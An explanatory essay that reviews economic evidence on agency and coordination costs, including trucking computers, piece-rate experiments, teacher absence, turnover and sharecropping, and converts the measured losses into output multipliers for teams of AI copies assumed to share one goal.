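# How much human organizations lose to agency and coordination costs, and what the losses imply for AI copies that share goals

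## What agency and coordination costs are

An organization usually gets less done than its members could if they all wanted the same thing and each knew what the others knew. Economists trace the shortfall to two sources. *Agency costs* come from differing interests. An employee takes a long lunch or a manager picks a friend as a supplier, and the organization pays supervisors and auditors to limit such behavior. *Coordination costs* come from fitting people's actions together, which takes time and can go wrong even when everyone wants the same result. Economists have estimated both costs for firms, farms and governments. These estimates bear on how much of the loss many copies of one AI system would avoid if they shared a single goal.

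Some writers expect a great deal. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that software copies of human brains would be far more productive if they were willing to sacrifice themselves for a common aim. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, described companies of AI copies with no conflict of interest among the staff and almost no miscommunication, though he was only 25 percent sure that the picture was roughly right. Neither of them estimated what human organizations lose now, and that figure sets a ceiling on this kind of gain, since copies cannot save a cost that nobody was paying. (That copies would share a goal at all is an assumption. Copying alone does not guarantee it.)

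### Agency costs

A *principal* wants something done, and an *agent* does it but may want something else. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the usual starting point for defining agency costs, adds that the principal gives the agent some power to decide. A chief executive is an agent of the shareholders, and a contractor is an agent of the ministry that hires it. Jensen and Meckling also find agency problems in universities, unions and government bureaus, and even between two people writing a paper together. They open with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not guard it as anxiously as partners guard their own.

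Differing interests would do little harm if the principal could see everything the agent did and contract on it. *Moral hazard* is the agent's freedom to act against the principal's interest because the principal cannot observe the action or contract on it. For example, when a truck driver also unloads and shelves the cargo, the dispatcher knows the distance and the arrival times, but not how the driver split his hours between driving and handling cargo. The driver can therefore unload slowly and make up the time by speeding. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) describes this temptation, drawing on visits to trucking firms.

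The speeding is paid for by the *residual claimant*, meaning whoever keeps what is left of the output after fixed payments such as wages and rent. A driver who owns his truck pays for the extra fuel and wear himself, but if he drives for a fixed wage, the truck's owner pays. Someone who does all the work and keeps all of the remainder has no agency problem, which is why the sole owner-manager is the natural benchmark in this literature. Large organizations cannot work this way, because a thousand employees cannot each keep the whole remainder.

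Jensen and Meckling split agency cost into three parts. *Monitoring* is what the principal spends on watching the agent and checking the work (they also include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules). *Bonding* is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance by guaranteeing compensation if he harms her. The *residual loss* is what the principal still loses, after sensible monitoring and bonding, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve her best.

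A made-up shop shows how the parts fit. Suppose it would yield $100,000 a year if its hired manager decided everything as the owner would, and $80,000 if nobody checked on him. The owner pays $4,000 for an audit. The manager pays $1,000 for an insurance policy that compensates her if cash goes missing. With both precautions in place the shop yields $92,000 before those two bills, so the residual loss is $8,000 and the agency cost is

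$4,000 + $1,000 + $8,000 = $13,000,

or 13 percent of what the shop could yield. That beats the $20,000 she would lose by doing nothing. If another audit cost a further $4,000 and recovered only $2,000, she would be right to go without it and put up with the remaining loss. Jensen and Meckling make the same point about managers who fail to maximize a firm's value: their failure is "perfectly consistent with efficiency", given what it would cost to stop them.

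The shop's agency cost includes both the audits, at 4 percent, and the bad decisions and missing cash, at 8 percent, so an economist who counted only one of these would underestimate it. Better auditing could recover only a little of the $13,000, whereas a manager who wanted what the owner wants would save her all of it, including the cost of the audits.

Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss by what the principal loses, but some of that may be the agent's gain. If the manager spends $500 of the shop's money on a chair that he values at $400, the owner loses $500, of which $100 is wasted and $400 is transferred to the manager. Agency cost as a share of *output* should count only the waste, but many of the available estimates do not separate it from the transfer.

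### Coordination costs

Things can still go wrong when everyone wants the same thing. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this case in their theory of teams. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as a set of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may hold different information. The theory covers how to divide decisions and information among the members, and the best rule for each member to follow given that division. The benchmark is the full-information result, which is what the team would achieve if every member could act on everything that any member knew.

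A simple example shows how a team can lose revenue even when all its members share a goal. A trucking firm has one spare truck each morning and can send it to depot A or depot B. Each depot has an extra load on half of all mornings, independently of the other, and carrying a load earns $100. The dispatcher and both depot managers care only about the firm's revenue. If the dispatcher hears nothing from the depots, she has to guess, and the firm earns an average of $50 a morning. If she knows which depots have loads, the firm earns $100 whenever at least one does, which happens on three mornings in four, for an average of $75. Without this information, the firm loses a third of the revenue it could earn.

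The dispatcher can pay to find out which depots have loads. Suppose each call to a depot takes $5 worth of staff time. If she calls both, she earns an average of $75 less $10, or $65. She does better by calling only A, then sending the truck there if it has a load and to B if it doesn't. This rule also earns $75 on average before the cost of calling, because A has a load on half the mornings and B has one on half of the others. With only one call to pay for, she nets $70. The second call is wasted, and team theory is meant to identify this sort of waste. Like agency cost, coordination cost therefore consists of spending to prevent a loss (here $5) plus any loss the spending fails to prevent (here none).

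Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, study a much bigger version. A resource manager divides supplies among many production processes, each run by a local manager. The output of a process depends on its supplies, the local manager's decision and a random factor. They compare two arrangements. In the first, the resource manager has full information but each local manager knows only local conditions. In the second, everybody has full information. Everyone in the model has the same aim, so any loss in the first arrangement relative to the second comes only from the local managers' lack of information.

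AI copies with a shared goal would be a team in this sense. Sharing a goal would remove the agency costs, but coordination costs would remain because one copy would not automatically know what another had just found out.

### Computers in American trucks

Agency and coordination costs are hard to separate in real organizations. A truck may run half empty because the driver dawdled, or because the dispatcher did not know where he was. Trucking is unusual because a change in equipment made it possible to separate the two costs, at least roughly.

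Before on-board computers, a truck driver beyond radio range (about 25 miles) stopped every three or four hours to telephone his dispatcher, who could not reach him in between. In the late 1980s firms began to install two kinds of on-board computer. *Trip recorders* logged when the engine ran, how fast the truck went and how long it stood at each stop. The driver handed over the data when he got back, so the firm could then see how he had behaved, but it was too late to use the data to find him another load. *Electronic vehicle management systems* recorded the same data, but also reported the truck's position in close to real time and let the dispatcher send messages to the cab. Comparing trucks that had these systems with trucks that had only recorders therefore comes close to isolating the value of better coordination.

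Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, made that comparison with the US Census Bureau's truck surveys of 1992 and 1997. He wanted to know how many miles a truck drove loaded while it was out working. The surveys reported only how many weeks a year each truck was in use, so a truck that went out once in a week counted the same as one that went out every day. Hubbard corrected for this using the trucks' age, assuming that firms send old trucks out less often but can load them just as fully when they do. The correction changed the results a good deal. Without it, trucks with recorders appeared to carry cargo 7.6 percent farther in 1997 than trucks without computers, and the advanced systems appeared to add no significant further gain.

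With it, the results reversed. Recorders were associated with 2.3 percent more loaded miles per working period, a difference Hubbard could not distinguish from zero. The advanced systems were associated with 12.7 percent more, and about 10 percentage points of that came from the coordination features. For an average truck, this meant about 8,200 extra loaded miles a year, or about five fewer empty or idle hours in a 40-hour week.

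The 12.7 percent may partly reflect differences between firms, because firms chose which trucks to equip and the surveys did not follow the same trucks over time. Firms that were already good at finding return loads may have bought more of the systems. Hubbard admits he cannot rule this out, but well-run firms would presumably have been among the early buyers, and he found no advantage for equipped trucks in 1992. His preferred explanation for the delay is that dispatching software improved and dispatchers needed time to learn to use the information. The estimate also held up when he controlled for the truck's home state and cargo.

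That figure is an average for the trucks that had the system, and only about a quarter of trucks had it. Across the whole industry, the gain was 3.3 percent, worth roughly $16 billion a year. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from about 15 percent of the fleet, trucks that pulled ordinary trailers over long distances. A truck that shuttled between the same two factories every day had little coordination loss to recover.

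The weak result for recorders is poor evidence that drivers' behavior cost nothing, because Hubbard's margin of error includes an effect of up to about 8 percent. Loaded miles also don't measure some of the damage, since a driver who speeds and brakes hard wears out the truck without covering fewer loaded miles.

Recorders did go along with a change in who owned the trucks. Baker and Hubbard looked at whether trucks belonged to the *shipper*, meaning the firm whose goods need moving, or to a carrier for hire. They sorted trucks into 2,773 groups by home state, cargo, trailer and distance, and compared each group's figures across 1987, 1992 and 1997. Where the share of trucks with recorders rose by 20 percentage points more than elsewhere, the share belonging to shippers rose by about 2 points more. Moving 20 percent of trucks from recorders to the advanced systems was associated with a shift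 of about 3 points toward carriers for hire.

Baker and Hubbard base their explanation on the driver's job. Shippers who run their own trucks tend to ask drivers to unload and sort goods as well as drive, and a driver with those duties can hide how he spends his time. Recorders made him easier to check, so giving drivers these duties became more attractive, and so did owning the trucks. Carriers for hire are better at finding loads from many different customers, and live information about trucks increased that advantage. If this is right, recorders should change nothing where drivers only drive, and Baker and Hubbard did find an effect for food and mixed cargo but close to none for raw materials and bulky goods. They put little weight on the overall size of the shift, and a further test, designed to rule out outside causes, was too imprecise to separate the two effects clearly.

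This evidence doesn't measure output, but it suggests that firms arrange jobs and ownership to keep agency costs down. If so, the loss an economist finds in a working firm is what remains after those arrangements. The same task can also raise both agency and coordination costs. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but needed a window of two to three hours when the driver had to handle the goods. Handling the goods raised the agency cost and made the next load harder to plan, which is one reason to be cautious about adding separately measured losses.

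### From a loss to a multiplier

Most estimates come as a percentage lost, while the question about AI copies is how many times more they could get done. The conversion is short. Let *P* be potential output, what an organization would produce without a given loss, and let *L* be the share of *P* that the loss takes away. Actual output is then (1 − *L*) × *P*. Removing the loss raises output from (1 − *L*) × *P* to *P*, so output grows by a factor of

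*P* / [(1 − *L*) × *P*] = 1 / (1 − *L*).

This factor is the *loss multiplier*.

| Loss, as a share of potential output | Loss multiplier | Gain over actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

When losses are small, the gain from removing them is about the size of the loss. The made-up shop, which loses 13 percent, has a multiplier of 1.15. The gain climbs steeply only toward the bottom of the table. Removing losses would let an organization get ten times as much done only if it had been wasting nine-tenths of its potential.

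The formula can convert Hubbard's gain into a loss. If the advanced systems raised loaded miles by 12.7 percent, the same trucks without them covered 1/1.127 of the loaded miles they could have, a loss of 11.3 percent. That loss is relative to a truck with 1997 equipment. Relative to a truck with full information, the coordination loss was probably larger.

If a loss is only partly eliminated, falling from *L* to a smaller share *M*, output grows by a factor of (1 − *M*) / (1 − *L*). For example, halving a 20 percent loss multiplies output by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

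The formula also works only if *L* is a share of potential output, and published figures are often shares of something else, such as payroll, revenue or a purchasing budget. If a firm spends 10 percent of its payroll on supervisors, and payroll is 60 percent of all its costs, supervision takes 6 percent of its costs. Doing without supervisors would then multiply output by 1.06, provided the firm could turn the savings into output at its usual rate. Putting the 10 percent straight into the formula would give 1.11 instead.

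## Shirking, absence and turnover among employees

Most employees earn the same this month whether they work hard or coast. Economists call coasting *shirking*, a form of moral hazard like the truck driver's slow unloading. Not turning up at all is an extreme case. Turnover is a different kind of loss. When someone leaves, the employer has to find and train a replacement, and gets less done in the meantime.

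### How an employee chooses effort

Extra effort tires a worker on a fixed wage but earns him no more money. If he also can't be fired, he works only as hard as habit, pride or loyalty leads him to.

Employers usually set a minimum standard and dismiss people who fall short of it. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, modeled what happens next. In his model a worker's well-being is

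income − *C*(*e*)/*A*,

where *e* is his output, *C*(*e*) is the burden of producing it and *A* is his ability. The burden climbs faster and faster as output rises, and an able worker feels it less. If one unit of output is worth 1, the efficient output is the point at which one more unit would burden the worker by exactly 1. When all workers are equally able and the employer can see what they produce, she can simply demand this amount. A fixed wage then loses nothing.

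Lazear's general result is that when abilities differ, a single output standard is too high for the least able worker on the payroll and too low for the most able. Suppose that fitting *e* windshields a day imposes a burden of *e*²/(2*A*) on an installer of ability *A*, measured in windshields' worth of value. His efficient output is *A*, so an installer of ability 2 should fit two a day and one of ability 4 should fit four. If the firm sets one wage and one standard, say 2.5 a day, the weaker installer strains to meet it and the stronger one stops there. Together they fit five windshields a day instead of six.

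A *piece rate*, a payment for each unit produced, lets each installer choose his own pace. If the rate equals the full value of a unit, he becomes the residual claimant on his own work and chooses the efficient output. With these numbers, the two installers' combined burden rises by about two-thirds of a windshield's worth when they produce the sixth windshield, so only about a third of the extra output is a net gain. Measurements of lost output therefore overstate how much better off people would be without the loss.

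Where the employer sees output only now and then, she has to rely on the chance of catching a shirker. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out the consequence. Say that taking it easy is worth $20 a day to a worker, and that on any day he has a 1 in 200 chance of losing his job for it. He will work properly only if losing the job would cost him at least

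$20 ÷ (1/200) = $4,000.

If a worker could walk into an identical job the next morning, dismissal would cost him nothing. The employer can make it costly by paying an *efficiency wage*, a wage higher than the worker could get elsewhere. For a worker who expects to stay 500 working days, a premium of $8 a day is enough to deter shirking (ignoring interest). Checking twice as often would halve the premium needed, so employers can choose between higher wages and more supervision. The premium is mostly a transfer to the worker, not lost output.

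Unemployment should also discourage shirking, because it makes a lost job harder to replace. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh (2016), in *Not Working at Work*, tested this with the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for a whole day. In recessions, a smaller fraction of workers reported any time at work spent not working, as the theory predicts, but those who reported some reported more of it. They explain both findings with a model in which workers differ in how much they like to loaf, so that as unemployment rises, the occasional loafers stop and the committed ones remain. Slack demand could also produce part of this pattern. A shop assistant with no customers is idle without shirking, so idle time is a poor direct measure of agency cost.

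### Windshields and trees

Experiments with pay come closer, because they change the worker's incentive but not the job. The best-known case is the Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. Its new managers moved installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. The new plan paid about $20 for each piece of glass installed, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. Because Safelite phased the plan in over 18 months, Lazear could compare installers on the two systems in the same month. He had 19 months of records on 3,707 people.

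The raw averages were 2.69 units a day on hourly pay and 3.23 on piece rates. Lazear adjusted for the month and year because demand for windshields depends on the weather and on how much people drive. The gap then widened to 0.36 in logarithms, which he reported as 36 percent. A log gap of 0.36 equals a 43 percent increase, close to the 44 percent in the published version, Lazear (2000).

Part of that gain came from people working harder, and part came from a change in who did the work (sorting), because piece rates attract fast installers and give them a reason to stay. To isolate effort, Lazear compared each installer's output before and after the switch. This reduced the estimated gain to 0.20 in logarithms, or 22 percent. On his figures, effort accounted for a little over half of the total gain. Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, a review of research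 on pay and hiring, describe the gain as "largely driven by sorting", a stronger claim than Lazear's figures support.

Only the 22 percent gain is relevant to shirking, because when a fast installer moves to Safelite from a rival, Safelite gains and the rival loses. The same people produced 22 percent more on piece rates than on hourly pay, so their output on hourly pay was 18 percent lower than on piece rates.

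The typical firm probably loses less than Safelite did. Safelite's profits rose after the switch, and Lazear concluded that the old pay system had been a mistake. Firms with little to gain from piece rates mostly never adopt them, so economists rarely see them switch. Safelite also already had a computer system that counted each installer's work, which it had bought mainly to control its stock. A firm without one would have to subtract the cost of building it. Lazear himself warned that his evidence shows that the choice of pay system matters, not that piece rates are good.

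The new managers may also have changed other things at the same time. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004) avoided this problem by running an experiment in a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree. Shearer picked nine men at random to plant on three blocks of land and drew lots to decide who worked on piece rates and who on a fixed daily wage. Each man worked equally long under both systems on every block where he planted. The planters did not know about the experiment. Managers told them that the firm had not yet agreed on a price for some of the land, and nobody questioned it.

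Over 120 planter-days, the men averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After weighting the three blocks, Shearer estimated that piece rates raised output by 20 percent over fixed wages. Equivalently, fixed wages lowered output by about 17 percent from the piece-rate level, which is close to the figure for Safelite.

The gain varied widely around the average. It was about 31 percent on one block and 8 percent on another, and one planter planted 15 more trees a day on piece rates while another planted 407 more. Planters on piece rates also tire. *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, a study of planters in the same province, found that their output fell by 3 to 5 percent over consecutive days of work, while planters on fixed wages did not slow down. An experiment lasting a few days may therefore overstate the gain from a permanent change.

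Shearer's most useful result for measuring agency costs is his estimate that a permanent fixed-wage policy, with pay set to match the lower effort, would raise the firm's cost per tree by only 2.7 percent. During the experiment, each tree cost the firm about 13 percent less on piece rates, but fixed-wage planters were getting nearly the same daily pay for easier days and would have accepted less. Under a permanent policy, the firm would get 17 percent fewer trees from each planter but would also pay each planter less. The loss from shirking is therefore much larger when measured by output per worker than by cost per tree.

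### When faster work is worse work

Both jobs suit piece rates unusually well because trees and windshields are easy to count and both employers could also police quality. A badly fitted windshield soon breaks, and Safelite knew who had installed it. The installer had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass. Under another arrangement, a random colleague had to do the repair unpaid, which led workers to put pressure on careless installers. The planting firm Shearer studied inspected the work and found no difference in quality between the two pay systems.

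Without such checks, workers on piece rates have a reason to rush. Suppose a switch from hourly pay to piece rates raises an installer's output from 3 windshields a day to 3.6, a gain of 20 percent, but also raises his share of faulty jobs from 2 to 10 percent. Sound installations rise from 2.94 a day to 3.24, a gain of only 10 percent. Counting all installations would therefore make the output lost under hourly pay look about twice as large as it was.

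Lawyers and doctors show the same problem on a larger scale. Hoffman and Stanton describe a study of an international law firm where strong incentives led lawyers to concentrate on billable hours and neglect mentoring. In New Jersey, hospitals offered doctors bonuses for cutting treatment costs. Many doctors worked at several hospitals, and they steered healthier patients to the ones that paid the bonus. Costs for comparable patients did not change. A chain of car dealerships offered staff a bonus that they would lose if they missed a target. This lowered sales by 5 percent, apparently because staff neglected work the bonus did not cover.

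Workers can also do deliberate harm, beyond neglecting their work. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports an experiment with more than 80 callers who asked donors for money. Paying callers by their rank against each other raised productivity but also led them to cheat and sabotage their colleagues' work.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, argue that a piece rate can even improve quality, because workers may infer that an employer who pays this way is good at checking their work. The improvement can last only as long as workers believe this. The windshield and tree figures are best read as losses in jobs where output can be counted and shoddy work is discovered, and we can infer little from them about the work of a lawyer or a manager.

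### What happens when nobody checks

Employers can also monitor workers more closely without changing their pay. Jackson and Schneider (2013) studied an auto-repair firm that gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20 percent higher, about the same effect as raising the mechanics' commission by 10 percent. Revenue is an imperfect measure here because mechanics can raise it by selling unnecessary repairs as well as by finding real faults. Part of the gain may also have come from the checklists serving as reminders, which would be a gain in coordination rather than honesty.

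Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran the opposite experiment and relaxed the checks. They worked with a telemarketing company whose 768 employees asked people by phone for donations to a nonprofit. Callers earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could raise their pay by inventing pledges. The company called back some of the supposed donors to detect false reports, and for the experiment it varied how much of this checking the callers noticed.

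In the simplest economic model, every employee is a "rational cheater" who cheats whenever the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Many of the callers behaved this way, making more false claims once the checks seemed to drop off, but many others did not. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, those who took advantage tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. Estimates based on a model in which everyone shirks as much as they can get away with will therefore overstate the loss. The experiment measured false claims but did not measure lost output.

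Teachers also vary in how they respond to performance pay. In an experiment discussed by Hoffman and Stanton, Brown and Andrabi asked teachers in a chain of private schools in Pakistan how they wanted their raises paid, then assigned the schools to different schemes. Pupils' test scores improved by 0.09 *standard deviations* (a unit based on how widely scores are spread) under teachers who wanted performance pay and got it, but by only 0.01 under those who got it despite wanting a flat raise. Most trials of teacher bonuses in the United States have produced little improvement. The 20 percent figure from tree planting therefore should not be applied to every job.

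### Absent teachers and nurses

The largest recorded losses come from public employees who do not turn up for work. For *Missing in Action*, Chaudhury, Hammer and colleagues (2006) sent enumerators on unannounced visits to primary schools and health clinics in Bangladesh, Ecuador, India, Indonesia, Peru and Uganda. On average, 19 percent of teachers and 35 percent of health workers were absent. In India, a quarter of government school teachers were absent, and only about half were teaching when the enumerators arrived.

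These figures are shares of the staff who should have been at the facility, and some of the absentees were ill, on approved leave or away on official duties. Still, the effort model explains why absence would be high. Salaries did not depend on attendance, and staff were almost never dismissed. In a sample of nearly 3,000 Indian government schools, only one head teacher reported that a teacher had been fired for repeated absence. Paying such teachers well above the market rate would not improve their attendance, because an efficiency wage works only if workers fear losing it.

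In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) tested the effect of tying teachers' pay to attendance. They worked with Seva Mandir, which runs small one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, India. In about half the schools, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher with the other children at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. Those teachers received 500 rupees a month plus 50 rupees for every day beyond the tenth that the photographs confirmed. Teachers in the other schools got a flat 1,000 rupees.

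Absence was 42 percent in the ordinary schools and 21 percent in the schools with cameras. Teachers therefore taught on 58 percent of days in the ordinary schools and 79 percent in the camera schools, so the ordinary schools lost 27 percent of the teaching days that the camera schools achieved. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the camera schools, so the teachers there were doing more than turning up to be photographed.

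The experiment changed both monitoring and pay, and a fifth of school days were still lost afterward. The effect is still larger than the one for windshields or trees, as one would expect where the employer had hardly tried to control absence before. A private firm with two-fifths of its staff absent would soon fail, and neither the 42 percent nor the 27 percent is a sensible guess for firms in general.

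Absence mattered much less at Safelite. Average hours of paid sick leave fell by almost 60 percent after the move to piece rates, but individual installers took about as much as before. The average fell because people who often called in sick left and the firm hired people who seldom did.

### What departures cost

When an employee leaves, the employer pays for advertising, interviews and training. It also bears less visible losses, because work goes undone while the post is empty and the newcomer works more slowly. Consultants usually estimate the cost of turnover by adding up estimates of these items. Boushey and Glynn (2012), in *There Are Significant Business Costs to Replacing Employees*, collected case studies of this kind and found that replacing an employee typically cost about a fifth of the leaver's annual salary, and much more for executives.

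Each departure costs a firm a fifth of the employee's annual salary, so the total cost depends on how often people leave. Safelite lost 3.5 percent of its installers a month, or about 42 a year for every 100 installer positions. At that rate, turnover would cost 8 percent of payroll, or 5 percent of total costs if payroll is 60 percent of them.

Lazear's data allow a rough check on one part of this. On hourly pay, a year of experience was associated with about 10 percent more output. If a new installer starts 10 percent behind and catches up steadily over a year, each departure loses 5 percent of a year's work, and 42 departures per 100 jobs lose about 2 percent of output. This estimate may be too high, because slow installers tend to leave early, which makes the gain from experience look larger than it is. Recruitment and empty posts add to the loss.

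Turnover can also be useful. At Safelite, the piece-rate plan raised departures by about 0.7 percentage points a month, but output rose because the plan also made the most productive installers more likely to stay relative to the rest. The harm from turnover depends on who leaves. Hoffman and Stanton report that a sales call center cut commissions in one division, lowering expected pay there by about 7 percent. More of the best salespeople left, most of the others stayed, and the firm lost more revenue from the departures than it saved on commissions.

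Accountants' estimates also assume that the firm would have avoided all these costs if the person had stayed. To test that, economists need departures unrelated to how the business is doing. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, followed daily sales in a retailer's small shops as staff came and went. They found fairly modest losses, partly because employees had to give notice, so the firm could start looking for replacements before they left.

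In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) studied the unexpected deaths of employees in small German firms. If a firm could hire an equally good replacement at once, a death should not affect colleagues' wages. They found that colleagues' wages rose on average, especially in the dead worker's own occupation, which suggests that employers wanted to keep people who could fill the gap. When the dead worker had specialized skills, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less, presumably because their work depended on those skills. This is good evidence that people are hard to replace, but the wage changes do not measure lost output, because they are partly a transfer from owners to staff.

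None of these studies supports a single rate for the whole economy. A shop that hires its next assistant during the notice period loses far less than a small engineering firm whose only specialist leaves. Only part of the cost is an agency cost, because even people who fully share their employer's aims retire, fall ill and follow their spouses to other cities.

### Gallup's estimate for the world

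Gallup, a polling company that also sells advice on managing staff, publishes a much larger figure. In its 2025 *State of the Global Workplace*, it estimated that a fully *engaged* workforce, one whose members are involved in their work and enthusiastic about it, would add $9.6 trillion to the world economy, or 9 percent of global GDP. That percentage is relative to actual output, and the equivalent loss is about 8 percent of potential output.

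The experiments offer a way to judge its size. Suppose every worker in the world responded as Shearer's tree planters did and got through 20 percent more work, while the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same. By a common rule of thumb, in which labor accounts for about 60 percent of production, output would rise by

1.2^0.6 − 1 ≈ 12 percent.

Gallup's 9 percent is therefore not absurd. But for it to be right, workers in every occupation would have to respond about three-quarters as strongly as the tree planters did. That includes the many occupations where nobody can count the output and those, like teaching in the United States, where bonuses have mostly achieved little.

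Gallup's method is also weaker than the total suggests, because it relies on the finding that business units with more engaged staff tend to perform better, and success can also make staff more engaged. Safelite's installers and Shearer's planters worked harder because their pay changed, and neither study measured whether they felt more enthusiastic. Gallup also counts lower absence and turnover among the benefits of engagement, so adding its figure to separate estimates for those two would count them twice.

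## Sharecropping as a test of lost effort

A *sharecropper* is a tenant farmer who pays the landlord a fraction of the crop, often half, instead of a fixed rent. His contract specifies exactly how much of any extra output he keeps, which an office worker's contract almost never does. Economists can therefore calculate how much the contract should reduce output and check the result by comparing real sharecropped farms with those of farmers who own their land or rent it for a fixed sum. An owner keeps the whole crop and a fixed-rent tenant keeps everything beyond the rent, so both are residual claimants on their own work.

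### How a share of the crop reduces effort

Suppose another day of weeding would add $10 to the harvest, and the farmer values his day at $6. If he owns the land, he weeds. If he has to give the landlord half the crop, he earns only $5 for the day and stays at home, even though the weeding would add more to the harvest than his day is worth to him.

To work out the total effect, let *e* stand for effort, meaning labor and anything else the farmer pays for himself, such as fertilizer. Each unit of effort costs him a constant amount *c*. The harvest is *A* × *e*^β, where *A* reflects the land and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the harvest responds to effort. If β is 0.5, for example, four times the effort produces twice the harvest. A tenant who keeps a share *s* chooses *e* to maximize

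*s* × *A* × *e*^β − *c* × *e*.

He stops when one more unit of effort would bring him just what it costs:

*s* × β × *A* × *e*^(β−1) = *c*, so *e* = (*s* × β × *A* / *c*)^(1/(1−β)).

His harvest is therefore proportional to *s*^(β/(1−β)). An owner has *s* = 1, and dividing the tenant's harvest by the owner's removes *A* and *c*:

output relative to full ownership = *s*^(β/(1−β)).

The loss depends heavily on β. If β is 0.2, a tenant on half shares produces 84 percent of what an owner would, and raising his share from 0.5 to 0.75 increases output by 11 percent. If β is 0.5, he produces half as much as an owner, and the same change in share increases output by 50 percent.

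The best-known experiment on sharecropping, in Uganda, found a gain of 60 percent from that change in the share. To match it, β has to satisfy

1.5^(β/(1−β)) = 1.6,

which gives β/(1−β) ≈ 1.16 and β ≈ 0.54. With that value, a half-share tenant produces 45 percent of an owner's output and a three-quarter-share tenant produces 72 percent.

As with the windshield installers, producing the extra output would have taken more effort. If the owner's harvest is worth $100, his effort costs him $54, leaving $46 net. The half-share tenant's harvest is worth $45 and his effort costs $12, leaving $33 for him and the landlord to divide. Output is 55 percent lower, but net value is just under 30 percent lower.

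### Marshall and Cheung

Alfred Marshall made this argument in 1890. He wrote that a farmer who gives up half the return will leave out any work whose total return is less than "twice enough to reward him." In 1969 the economist Steven Cheung replied that Marshall had overlooked what the landlord could do. According to *Transactional framework of sharecropping* (Chew, 1998), Cheung held that competition among tenants forces each of them to work past the point where his own share of the added return is worth the extra work. The landlord can write the required amount of work into the contract and find someone else if the tenant refuses. In his view, the tenant therefore works as hard as an owner would, so sharecropping causes no loss.

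Cheung's reply depends on the landlord being able to enforce the contract. One objection, in lecture notes from NC State (2017), is that his model assumes enforcement costs nothing and treats the landlord as a monopolist who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. According to the same notes, a tenant may also work harder than his share alone would justify if he fears losing the lease. D. Gale Johnson made a similar argument in 1950, noting that leases are usually short and that a landlord can compare a tenant's crop with those on neighboring farms before renewing. Chew expected Cheung's result to be rare, appearing only where monitoring is exceptionally close, for instance when the landlord farms the next plot with hired workers.

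Landlords could avoid the lost effort by charging a fixed rent. But the tenant would then owe the rent even when the rains fail, and a poor family may not be able to take that risk. Sharecropping splits the risk between landlord and tenant, so part of the lost effort is what they give up in exchange for insurance.

### Comparing a farmer's own land with his rented land

Comparing sharecroppers with owners would not settle the dispute, because owners may be better farmers or have better tools. Shaban (1987), in *Testing between Competing Models of Sharecropping*, avoided this problem by comparing the plots a household owned with those it sharecropped. He used records from eight Indian villages where most tenants also owned some land.

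Output was about 32 percent lower on sharecropped plots than on owned ones. Differences in irrigation explained two-fifths of this gap, and differences in plot value explained another tenth. Shaban attributed the rest, 16 percent of output on the owned plots, to the contract. (Chew writes that owned land yielded 16.3 percent more, but the table he reproduces divides by output on owned land.) Among plots that grew only sorghum, the figure was 28 percent. Households also put less work into sharecropped land, including 21 percent less labor by men of the family and 47 percent less by women. Shaban concluded that landlords did not enforce effort in the way Cheung described.

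A household with both kinds of land can move its effort from the shared plot to its own, which would make the gap larger than for a family that only sharecrops. Evidence from Nepal is consistent with this. Chew reports that Acharya repeated Shaban's comparison there and found output 15 percent lower on a household's sharecropped plots than on the plots it owned. When Acharya instead compared part-owners' land with that of families who only sharecropped, the gap was 1 percent. Chew, however, attributes the smaller gap to differences between families that blurred the second comparison.

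Braido (2005), in *Evidence on the Incentive Properties of Share Contracts*, used more years of data from the same Indian villages and reached the opposite conclusion from Shaban's. He too found that a farmer's owned plots were more productive, by about 23 percent after he allowed for irrigation, soil type and land value. But those measures capture land quality imperfectly, and owners may keep their best land for themselves because tenants have less reason to look after the soil. Farmers have good reason to put less work into poor land whether or not they own it, so the gap may reflect the quality of the land rather than the contract.

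Braido found that the gap disappeared once he took account of how much labor and other inputs each plot received. That alone proves little, because Marshall predicted that sharecroppers would use too few inputs. Braido's better test was whether sharecroppers used too few inputs for the land they had. In the model above, a farmer's effort costs *s* × β of the harvest's value, so a half-share tenant should spend half as much on effort per rupee of harvest as an owner. Braido found that labor cost about 36 percent of the harvest on sharecropped plots and only about 1 percentage point more on owned ones. He also found that fixed-rent plots did no better than sharecropped plots, even though a fixed-rent tenant keeps any extra crop.

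His results seriously challenge the 16 percent figure, but they don't rule out a loss. Fewer than 2 percent of the plots were on fixed rent. Landlords in these villages also usually shared the cost of most inputs, which gives a tenant less reason to skimp on them.

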